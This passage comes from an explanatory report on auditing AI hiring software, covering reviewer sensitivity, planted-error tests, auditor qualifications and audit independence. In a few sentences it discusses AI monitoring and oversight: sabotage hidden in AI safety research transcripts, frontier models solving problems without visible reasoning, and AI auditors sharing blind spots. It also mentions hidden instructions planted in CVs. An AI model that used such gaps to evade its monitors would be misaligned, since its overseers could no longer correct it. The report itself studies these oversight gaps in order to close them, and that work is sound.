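A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the examiner showed Ana and Ben one right and one wrong recommendation, Ana would identify the wrong one about 77% of the time and Ben 51% of the time.

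With 50 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.4 for Ana and ±0.5 for Ben, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten errors, Ana's margin would double to about ±0.8, and a single lucky catch could noticeably change her result.

The distinction between sensitivity and response bias affects what the hospital group should do next. If a manager tells Ben to be more critical and he doubles his overrides to 130, he will catch about 14 wrong recommendations and overturn about 116 right ones. Training that only warns recruiters about automation bias could have the same effect. Ben needs help seeing which recommendations are wrong, such as more time, better explanations or practice on known errors.

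The test does not yet show that automation bias caused the misses, because Ana and Ben may be poor judges of CVs. To find out, the examiner can give the same 50 applications to a comparable group of recruiters without any recommendation. If that group judges 35 of them correctly on average, while recruiters who see the wrong recommendation judge only 20 correctly, the recommendation accounts for the difference of 15.

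### Whether the overrides help

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding goals for the people overseeing a system: to take over when it fails, to detect its individual errors, and to work with it so well that together they do better than either would alone.

Ana detects errors but falls well short of that last goal. The program made 50 mistakes in the test. She corrected 20 of them and introduced 45 new ones, so 75 of the final decisions were wrong. After Ben's review, 101 were wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the hospital group would have done better to accept every recommendation. Even with the best possible threshold for her level of sensitivity, Ana would override only four or five recommendations and correct about one more mistake than she introduced.

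But mistakes are rarely equally serious. A needless interview takes an hour or so, while a wrongful rejection can keep someone out of a job. Ana's review is worthwhile if correcting one of the program's mistakes matters at least 2.25 times as much as avoiding one of her own. The examiner should therefore count overrides that reinstate a rejected applicant separately from those that reject a recommended one.

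Neither Article 14 nor AESIA's guide sets a minimum d′ or a maximum number of new mistakes, so the hospital group has to choose its own limits. As with bias tests, it should choose them before it sees the results.

### Errors that no single recruiter can see

Some errors are invisible in any individual case. Suppose the three-point gap between men and women in the earlier example, where scores had a standard deviation of 15, is an unfair penalty. A recruiter trying to tell from a single score whether the program had applied the penalty would have a d′ of only 3/15, or 0.2. An analyst comparing 400 men with 400 women could detect the gap far more easily, because the difference in their averages would be 2.8 times its standard error.

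Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. Recruiters correct individual recommendations as they work. Developers look for patterns across many decisions and retrain the system if necessary, and compliance staff make sure the system meets legal and contractual requirements. An examiner should check that each layer receives the information it needs. If the hospital group never sends its decisions back to Penhallow, the developers cannot see the three-point gap, and training recruiters better will not help the developers find it.

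### Objections to planted errors

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. A recruiter may read every CV carefully during the test and skim them a week later. The test is therefore better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight, since a recruiter who misses obvious errors under observation is unlikely to catch them on a busy afternoon. The examiner can reduce the problem by giving recruiters their usual workload and time limit, and by telling them that they will be tested but not when.

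The frequency of errors also affects how many a reviewer misses. In a 2005 search task modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the hospital group's test, one recommendation in ten is wrong. If the real figure is one in a hundred, Ana will probably miss a larger share of the errors than the test suggests.

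Planting errors in everyday work could harm real applicants, so AESIA confines forced errors to test environments. Airport software avoids this problem by adding an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifying the screener. The hospital group could similarly add invented applicants to a live list without changing any real scores. Ten extra CVs in a list of 400 would take a recruiter about six minutes at the usual pace. An invented applicant with a high score could take a place in the top 20 and keep recruiters from seeing a real applicant. The examiner should therefore have recruiters read one extra CV for each such applicant, and reveal the invented ones before anyone sends an invitation.

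Human oversight is harder to assess when nobody knows the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. To prove that automation bias led a recruiter to follow the program wrongly, someone must know whom an unbiased recruiter would have chosen. Langer and colleagues see the same difficulty in judging fairness, because definitions of fairness conflict.

The examiner can avoid this problem by planting errors of fact. For instance, the program could reject a nurse for lacking a professional registration that her CV plainly lists. Such a test shows whether recruiters check the program's claims, but not whether they would recognise an unfair penalty for a career gap. Using the panel's verdicts tests more of the recruiters' job. But if the examiner keeps only the applications on which the whole panel agrees, she is left with the easiest ones, and the d′ she measures will be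 too high.

The time required limits how often anyone can repeat the exercise, since each recruiter needs almost 17 hours to review 500 applications at two minutes each. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear whether every software update or change of staff calls for a new test. The hospital group could test a random sample of its recruiters each year and run a shorter test after a major update.

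### Agents that act faster than people can review

Penhallow's planned assistant, which writes to applicants and books interviews, would be even harder to oversee. Suppose a fault makes it send a rejection every two seconds, and a recruiter needs four minutes to notice the alert, understand it and press the stop button. Even if the button works, 120 people will have received a rejection by then. A checklist that only records whether the button exists would miss this problem.

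The examiner should therefore measure the delay. In a test environment, she can trigger the fault without warning and count the messages that go out before the assistant stops. The draft European standard has clauses on reaction times and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review suits reversible actions, such as a provisional booking, but it comes too late for an applicant who has read a rejection and accepted another job.

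Reading the assistant's account of its own reasoning may not help much. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A limit outside the model is more dependable. If Penhallow's software holds every rejection for a day, a recruiter has time to review a sample and cancel the batch. If the software instead pauses the assistant after 20 messages until a person approves more, the same fault reaches at most 20 applicants, however slowly the recruiter reacts. The examiner can test either limit directly, but for the second she would also have to check that recruiters read the messages before they approve the next 20.

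## What auditors must know, and whether their competence changes the result

Planting errors for recruiters to catch takes some knowledge of experimental psychology. Reading a bias report takes statistics, and red teaming is a separate skill, so few people are good at all three. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) noted that researchers had called for a profession of algorithm auditors but had said little about what its members should know. It argued that auditors need expertise in the subject as well as training in a standard audit process, as financial auditors do. A year later, ISO/IEC 42006 set minimum qualifications for people who audit AI management systems.

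### The minimum for an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor

According to the clauses that NABCB reprints, a certification body must make sure that each auditor:

- has professional education or training at university level,
- has worked full-time in information technology (IT) or data protection for at least four years, and has at least a year of AI-related experience,
- has completed at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems and audit management,
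- has spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in at least three such audits, in the last five years, and
- keeps her knowledge of AI and auditing up to date.

An auditor must already have worked under a more experienced auditor and taken part in at least one surveillance audit and one initial or recertification audit. These earlier audits can concern any management system, such as one for quality.

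The wording leaves open whether the year of AI work can fall within the four years, and what that work must involve. Someone who spent a year training models for hiring would qualify, and a data-protection lawyer who spent a year reviewing chatbot contracts might too.

The equivalent standard for information-security auditors used to require four years of IT work too, but its 2024 edition requires only "sufficient" experience. European Accreditation's *Question 49.1 ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006* (2025) confirms that each certification body decides how much is sufficient. Fixed minimums for AI auditors are easier to enforce, but an auditor can meet all of them without ever calculating an impact ratio.

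A team leader must also have taken an active part in all stages of at least three management-system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Until the end of 2027, audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, may therefore count instead, so the person who leads Penhallow's audit may never have audited an AI management system before.

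The experience and training criteria also apply to the staff who review audit reports and handle appeals. Someone who only makes the certification decision can have more general knowledge, as long as a different person reviews the report.

### What the team needs only collectively

ISO/IEC 42006 accepts that one person may not have all the skills an audit needs. It therefore separates what every auditor must know from what the team can share:

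| Subject | Who must know it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, basic AI concepts and the AI life cycle | Every auditor |
| Principles of auditing and management practice | Every auditor |
| Terms, processes and risks of the client's business, here recruitment | Every auditor |
| All the reference controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and how companies implement them | The team collectively |
| Risk assessment, impact assessment, data quality and bias | The team collectively |
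| Machine learning and software development | The team collectively |

One member can therefore supply all the team's knowledge of bias. The lists do not include misuse or human oversight by name, so a team has to cover them through its knowledge of risk and impact assessment.

The standard also leaves the required depth of knowledge to the certification body. For bias, it refers to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027. One certification body might accept an auditor who has read the report and can explain a true-positive rate, while another might require her to recalculate a client's results from the raw data. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to show that their methods of evaluating competence are effective, but it doesn't prescribe a common examination.

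Suppose a certification body wants to send Penhallow two auditors. The leader spent six years in computer security, including the last year checking AI products, and has done information-security audits. Her colleague is a data-protection specialist. After training, both meet the minimum for individual auditors, but neither knows much about measuring bias, so the certification body must change the team or add someone who does.

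### Technical experts

The extra person can be a technical expert. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an expert advises the auditors and works under their direction, but may not act as an auditor and must be accompanied by one. At Penhallow, a statistician could read the bias reports and explain that a trial was too small. The auditors would still decide whether that was a nonconformity.

The two standards seem to count an expert's time differently. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it from the duration of the audit. The times in the ISO/IEC 42006 table relate to the activities of the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". Penhallow's audit should take 13.7 days. If the statistician needs two days and her time is excluded, Penhallow pays for 15.7 days of work. If her time is included, the total stays at 13.7 days and the auditors have two fewer.

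ISO/IEC 42006 supplements the older standard and does not explicitly cancel the exclusion, so leaving out the expert's time seems the safer interpretation. This reading also makes expertise more expensive, which gives a certification body competing on price a reason to decide that its auditors already know enough about bias.

### What the EU expects of assessors

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to always have enough people with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets no minimum number of years of experience. The body can buy in outside work, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge that work. The staffing rule suits a field that changes quickly, but leaves the national authority to decide what "enough" means. Jacobs and colleagues add that the requirements on an assessment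 body depend on which assessment procedure the law assigns to the product.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models (large models that can do many tasks), is developing a scoring system for outside evaluators. The Commission's October 2026 report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes a workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess, be skilled in evaluating models, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

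A score could distinguish between evaluators who all meet a minimum, which the ISO rules cannot do. But it could also reward the wrong things, such as a long list of publications. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with a record of evaluating such models or shaping thinking on their governance. The Office may therefore score some of the organisations that advised it.

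The criteria apply to evaluators that providers engage to assess models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They do not cover experts the Commission itself appoints. The Office may still change its views. The scheme does not cover Penhallow's auditors, but the company that supplies Penhallow's language model might have to use evaluators it does cover.

### What studies of AI audits have found

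All these rules assume that a more competent auditor reaches a better result. The most direct way to test this would be to have many auditors with different skills assess the same system. Such studies are still rare for AI, and the closest ones do not test certification auditors.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make AI shopping assistants produce harmful or faulty answers. Each person worked both with and without help from AI agents, which suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without this help and 14.2% with it. The assistants would therefore have looked much less safe when the same people tested them with the agents' help. The experiment did not test whether training or experience has a similar effect.

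*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested people with varying experience and found that individual auditors missed most of the faults planted in research records.

Equal skill does not guarantee the same findings either. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and asked a range of AI systems to find them. On astrophysics papers, systems with similar detection rates often caught different errors. The correlation between two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean they caught exactly the same errors. Human auditors may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to judge a team by its average detection rate alone.

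### 16,795 factory audits

Much larger studies exist outside AI. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social-auditing companies carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that wanted to know how their suppliers treated workers. Auditors used a common list of possible violations, such as child labour, underpayment and blocked emergency exits, and marked each as present or absent. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

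The number varied with who did the audit:

| Characteristic of the audit team | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Each extra skills course taken by the best-trained member | About 2% more |
| Longer service of the longest-serving member | More, but at a diminishing rate |
| Women and men, compared with men only | 7% more |
| Women only, compared with men only | 6% more |
| At least one member who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
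| At least one member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More members trained in a particular certification standard | No clear difference |

The skills courses taught auditors, for example, how to detect a manipulated payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Experience had a larger effect at first. By the study's rounded figures, a team whose longest-serving member had five years with the company would report roughly a fifth more violations than one where that member had one year, and the gains would stop after about nine years.

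These results give little support to the requirement in ISO/IEC 42006 for university-level education and training in AI management-system audits. In the factories, neither graduate education nor training in a certification standard made a clear difference, but practice in uncovering specific problems did. The comparison is loose because nearly all the factory auditors had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study could not test what happens without one. Still, an AI auditor's 24 hours of training would probably be better spent finding faults in real bias reports than learning the structure of the standard.

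Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes lasting differences between factories, and allowed for team size, earlier audits and who paid, among other things. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. But it might also have sent better-trained teams when it expected trouble, and those teams would then have reported more violations regardless of their skill. A statistical test found no sign of this bias. Because the study was not an experiment, the researchers could not rule out other hidden causes, and they called for randomised trials.

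A longer list of violations also doesn't prove that an audit was more accurate, because nobody knew how many violations each factory had. Trained auditors may have noticed more violations, or they may have been stricter about recording the ones that all auditors noticed.

Auditors can miss even plain physical faults. Short and colleagues recall a 2012 fire that killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory against a labour standard weeks earlier. A biased ranking is harder to see than a locked door, so skill may matter more in AI audits than in factory audits, but nobody has measured this.

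### How often auditors agree

There is less evidence on ISO audits. In a thesis on quality-management audits, Kuceja described a lack of studies on how effective certification bodies' audits are. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024), in *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, found that procedures and documents were inconsistent among certification bodies, and attributed this to some bodies interpreting the general auditing guidelines in their own way. Neither work gives a figure for how often two audits of the same company would reach the same result.

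The share of items on which two auditors agree is the simplest measure, but it can be very misleading. In an example from Quality Magazine, 95% of a factory's parts are good, so an inspector who calls every part good is right 95% of the time without being able to recognise a defect.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of AI models as auditors, gives the formula:

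κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the auditors' verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two auditors separately check 100 controls at a company larger than Penhallow. Auditor A reports 15 failures and auditor B reports 10:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
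|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 controls, which sounds reassuring. But two people who passed 85% and 90% of the controls at random would agree on most of them too:

p_e = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

Of the 20 controls that at least one auditor failed, both failed only five, so the company's list of problems would depend heavily on which auditor it got. The kappa estimate is rough, since with 100 controls its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.64.

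Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each auditor had failed half the controls and they had agreed on 85% of them, kappa would have been 0.70. A certification body that compares its auditors by kappa should therefore use cases with similar failure rates.

*Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* measured how often auditors agree, though on patient records rather than medical devices. Three auditors checked records from a chiropractic teaching clinic. They agreed on 82% of verdicts on objective items (kappa 0.59) and 70% on subjective items (kappa 0.44). Much of an AI audit is subjective in this sense. Two auditors can easily agree on whether Penhallow filed its quarterly bias report, but will find it harder to agree on whether its impact assessment took applicants' interests seriously.

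*Improving Inter Assessor Reliability for Health Service Accreditation* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2014) reviewed research on consistency among assessors. Its main themes included assessors' selection, training and experience.

Agreement between auditors does not show that they are accurate, because two auditors who had learned the same mistake would agree on it and both be wrong. In the example, all 15 failures A found might be real, in which case B missed ten and reported five that were not. Kappa would be the same if B were right instead. The New York State Comptroller's auditors and the city's reviewers disagreed widely about the same bias audits, but their disagreement did not show who had judged the audits correctly.

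### Where a skill gap enters each assessment

Suppose Penhallow shows its auditors the report on its trial with 400 men and 200 women. The report describes the seven-percentage-point gap in selection rates as "not statistically significant (p = 0.07)". The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the program treated both groups alike. An auditor who knows only that 0.05 is the usual threshold would accept the conclusion. A statistician would work out that a trial this size had only about a 44% chance of producing a significant result even if the true gap were seven points.

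Auditors need more than statistics to assess bias. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), expert-led audits often miss serious problems that ordinary users notice quickly, partly because some harms appear only in particular settings. A parent returning to work, for example, might ask about career gaps before a statistician would.

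Auditors who overlook a type of misuse usually do so when they list what could go wrong. A team leader from information security will probably think of hidden instructions in a CV. If she has never seen a company choose whom to make redundant, she may not think that a retailer could use the system to score its own staff. An employment lawyer might think of the staff scoring but miss the hidden instructions. Neither would write anything false in her report, but nobody would test the misuse she had missed.

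An auditor who has never run an experiment might assess human oversight only by counting overrides, which wouldn't show the difference between Ana and Ben. She might also plant errors that are easier to catch than the program's real ones. Suppose 40 of her 50 planted errors are glaring and ten are subtle, and recruiters catch 90% of the glaring ones and 20% of the subtle ones. She would report that recruiters catch 76% of errors. If nine in ten of the program's real errors are subtle, the true figure is 27%.

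The certification body's reviewers have a good chance of catching a misread p-value if the bias report is in the file. They are less likely to notice that a test or a type of misuse was left out, because the file may contain no sign of the omission.

### Witnessed audits and planted faults

As one remedy, ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certification bodies to have a competent evaluator watch a new auditor conduct an audit before they authorise her, and to observe her again from time to time. The evaluator can see whether she asks follow-up questions or accepts the first document she gets. But he doesn't know what faults the client has, and can notice that she missed one only if he would have found it himself. If both are information-security specialists, for example, they could miss the same problem with a bias test.

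A certification body could solve that problem by writing the complete records of an invented company, planting 20 faults in them, and asking its auditors to find the faults. It should also include sound records that look suspicious, because an auditor who reports everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

One exercise gives only a rough estimate of an individual auditor's skill. An auditor who finds 12 of the 20 faults has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. To distinguish reliably between a 60% auditor and a 40% auditor, the body would need to test each on almost 100 faults. Such exercises are therefore better for evaluating a training course than for ranking individuals. The body could randomly assign 60 auditors to either a course on bias statistics or their usual training, and compare how many faults each group finds. This would be the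 kind of experiment Short and colleagues wanted, with the addition of known faults.

The results could also help certification bodies form audit teams. Suppose two auditors each find half the faults. If their findings were independent, together they would find 75%. With correlations like those among the AI reviewers, they would find between 62% and 70%. A certification body would gain most from pairing people who miss different faults, such as a statistician and a former recruiter.

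### Endorsements and shared cases

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the leading AI companies, with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. An endorsement in bias testing or human oversight would give a client more information than the general minimum does. But auditors should have to earn it by finding faults in practical cases, since attending a course may have as little effect as the standard-specific training did in the factory study.

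Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. This would be difficult for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from outsourcing audits to other organisations. Certification bodies can still contract individual auditors and experts, so a small one could hire a statistician for two days.

Shared test cases would make it possible to compare certification bodies. An accreditation body could send them all the same invented file, then compare their findings with each other and with the file's known faults. Checking against the known faults would reveal mistakes that all auditors make, which comparing auditors only with each other would miss. The cases would have to change regularly because auditors would soon learn the answers.

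AI tools might narrow the gap more cheaply, since they raised the success rate so much in Park and colleagues' experiment. But the participants often accepted the tool's assessments and draft reports with few changes. An auditor who does the same relies on a machine's judgement, much like a recruiter who follows Penhallow's ranking. A certification body should therefore test the auditor and her tool together, on a set of files that includes some the tool gets wrong.

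Customers could also put pressure on certification bodies if they knew who had carried out the audits. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that every evaluation report state the evaluators' expertise, experience and credentials, because readers otherwise cannot judge whether the evaluators had the necessary skills. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to include this, but the certification body must give its client background information on each member of the audit team on request. The hospital group could ask Penhallow to request that information and pass it on. If the whole team came from information security, the group would have good reason to order its own test for bias.

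## How payment, independence and access affect what an audit finds

A skilled auditor may still leave a fault out of her report because she wants the client to hire her again, or miss one because the client never showed her the evidence. The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from polluting factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under rules that looked strict, audit teams needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An audit that included every measurement would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors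 were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and about half of them stayed under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
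- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
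| Particulate readings just below the limit on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit. Re-measurement put the figure at 59%.

The audit firms filed false reports because of their financial incentives, not because they couldn't measure pollution. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the reformed system applied.

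Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Plants far above the limit received most of the regulator's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, and other plants had less reason to clean up.

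### What AI certification could copy

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without auditing any better. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some checks. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group just as the accuracy bonus began, which is separate, weaker evidence for the bonus. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve very little.

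An accreditation body could assign AI certifiers at random, drawing Penhallow's from a list of those with the right expertise. But the list may be short. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned certifier could buy a certificate from an unaccredited firm. A company couldn't avoid a compulsory assessment this way, but the AI Act lets a provider choose its notified body. A new auditor also needs time to learn a complicated system, and for such audits Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

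Clients can pay for audits directly rather than through a central fund. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random. Plants there pay for their own audits at a fixed price. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid.

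ISO/IEC 42006 already provides a rough substitute for the fixed fee by setting the length of an audit, though not its price. If a firm offered Penhallow its 13.7-day audit for €5,000, it would have €365 per auditor day to pay an experienced auditor and cover its own overheads. Penhallow's customers would have reason to suspect that the firm planned to do less work, as auditors did in Gujarat.

Re-checks would also work for some parts of an AI audit. Just as a second team can measure the same chimney ten days after an audit, a second auditor can recalculate Penhallow's impact ratios, provided that Penhallow has kept the data and the version of the model that was audited. But if the two auditors disagree about whether an impact assessment was thorough, neither is clearly wrong, and a bonus for "accuracy" would only reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

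Re-checking even a modest share of reports could deter false ones. If an auditor files ten false reports and an accreditation body re-checks a random 20% of all reports, the chance that it picks at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it re-checks 5%, the chance is 40%.

The effect on emissions in Gujarat would be hardest to reproduce, because auditors there report to a regulator that can close a plant. Penhallow's auditors report to their certification body and to Penhallow. Penhallow could lose its certificate after an honest report, but no authority would learn why.

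### What the impartiality rules leave in place

The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers focus on a different conflict of interest, that of auditors judging their own work. According to the clauses NABCB reprints, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not act as a client's external data protection officer or recommend specific solutions for the client's AI systems. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds that this ban applies even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment".

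A certification body may still give a client some help. It may teach public courses that cover only generic information, and it may visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. During the audit, it may point out an opportunity for improvement without saying how to act on it. An auditor may therefore tell Penhallow that its override logs would be more useful if they included the reasons for each override, but may not design the form for recording them.

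ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests that a person who has advised a client on its management system should wait two years after that work ends before helping to certify the client. The same period applies if the advice came from a company related to the certification body. A consultant may not advertise that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular certifier.

Penhallow still chooses the certification body, pays it and can go elsewhere next time. The certification body must evaluate its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the clauses that require this do not limit the share of income that may come from one client. They also treat commissions for referring new clients as a possible threat to manage, without banning them outright. A certification body that earned 30% of its income from one software group could comply by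 documenting the risk and how it keeps that risk acceptably low.

These rules still prevent a serious problem, because a firm that had designed Penhallow's bias test would be reluctant to call it inadequate, whoever paid for the audit. But in Gujarat, auditors falsified readings for clients they had never advised.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also fail because it sees only what the client prepares for it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women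 had the implants.

Courts disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have done. A German patient argued that it would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim, but accepted in a separate case in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

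Whether or not the fee influenced TÜV Rheinland, its auditors had little chance of catching a breast implant manufacturer that lied to them if they came only by appointment and did not check what the company bought. EU law now requires surprise audits of manufacturers of such implants at least once every five years.

A similar deception is easy with software, because Penhallow could show its auditors one version of the program and sell another. But surprise checks are also cheap. A month after the audit, the hospital group's examiner could run 200 test CVs through an ordinary customer account and compare the scores with those Penhallow gave her. If the scores differ and Penhallow claims to have changed nothing, she has found a discrepancy that a scheduled visit would not have revealed.

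### When the client withholds evidence

Clients can also restrict access openly. Before an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any relevant information is too confidential or sensitive for the auditors to see. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body must then judge whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If it can't, it has to tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the two agree on access. They must also agree on how to protect trade secrets and other sensitive material.

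Suppose Penhallow withholds the ten years of hiring decisions that it used as training data and offers a two-page summary instead. The auditor can still check that Penhallow has a procedure for reviewing data quality and that someone signed the review, but not whether the review was right. One certification body might accept this, since the certificate concerns the management system, while another might refuse.

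Payment also affects this decision. A certification body that refuses to certify Penhallow loses the fee, at least for a while, and Penhallow may find a competitor that asks for less information. A customer would probably never know, because a certificate does not have to state what information the client withheld.

Confidentiality rules make it even harder for outsiders to find out. The certification body must keep confidential almost everything it learns about Penhallow that Penhallow hasn't made public, including what complainants and regulators tell it. It needs Penhallow's written consent to pass this information to a third party, unless the law or a contract, such as the one with its accreditation body, requires it to. Few companies would let an auditor read their incident log without such a rule. But if a rejected applicant sent the certification body good evidence of bias, the rule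 would also keep that evidence from the hospital group.

### Grading how independent an audit is

Auditing codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading it instead, from 0 to 3, on three separate scales. Their proposal concerns AI agents. They consider an ordinary model audit sufficient for a program that scores applications for a human to decide, so Penhallow's ranking would not need this treatment. Its planned assistant, which writes to applicants and books interviews, might:

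| What the grade measures | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | Penhallow's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The developer reviews itself | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | 2: a separate firm that Penhallow pays |
| Whether the auditor and the system could fail for the same reason | An AI auditor runs on the same model | A person or a conventional program repeats the important checks | 3: human auditors repeat the checks |
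| Who could have altered the evidence | The only evidence is the agent's own account | A protected computing environment proves how the records came about | 1: Penhallow controls the logs |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so Penhallow's audit would get a 1. Paying for the audit from a central fund would not raise that grade while Penhallow could still edit the logs.

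The second scale matters when one AI system checks another. Suppose the assistant and an AI auditor each miss a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss a fault) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 9% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 19.5%. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, because n auditors whose misses have correlation ρ are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

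Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated that a conventional internal audit of an agent, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model, not from real audits, and depends on assumptions such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has noticed. The general warning about shared models is more convincing than the percentage.

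Using the lowest grade as the overall result can also hide differences between audits. An audit with grades of 2, 3 and 1 gets the same overall result as one with three 1s, although the first is clearly better. Customers should therefore ask for all three grades. They should also ask what the evidence covers, because a record can be genuine and still incomplete. For example, a tamper-proof log of the assistant's e-mails doesn't cover messages it sent through another channel. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record include whether the observation finished, which cases it came from and what it left out.

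### Assurance levels

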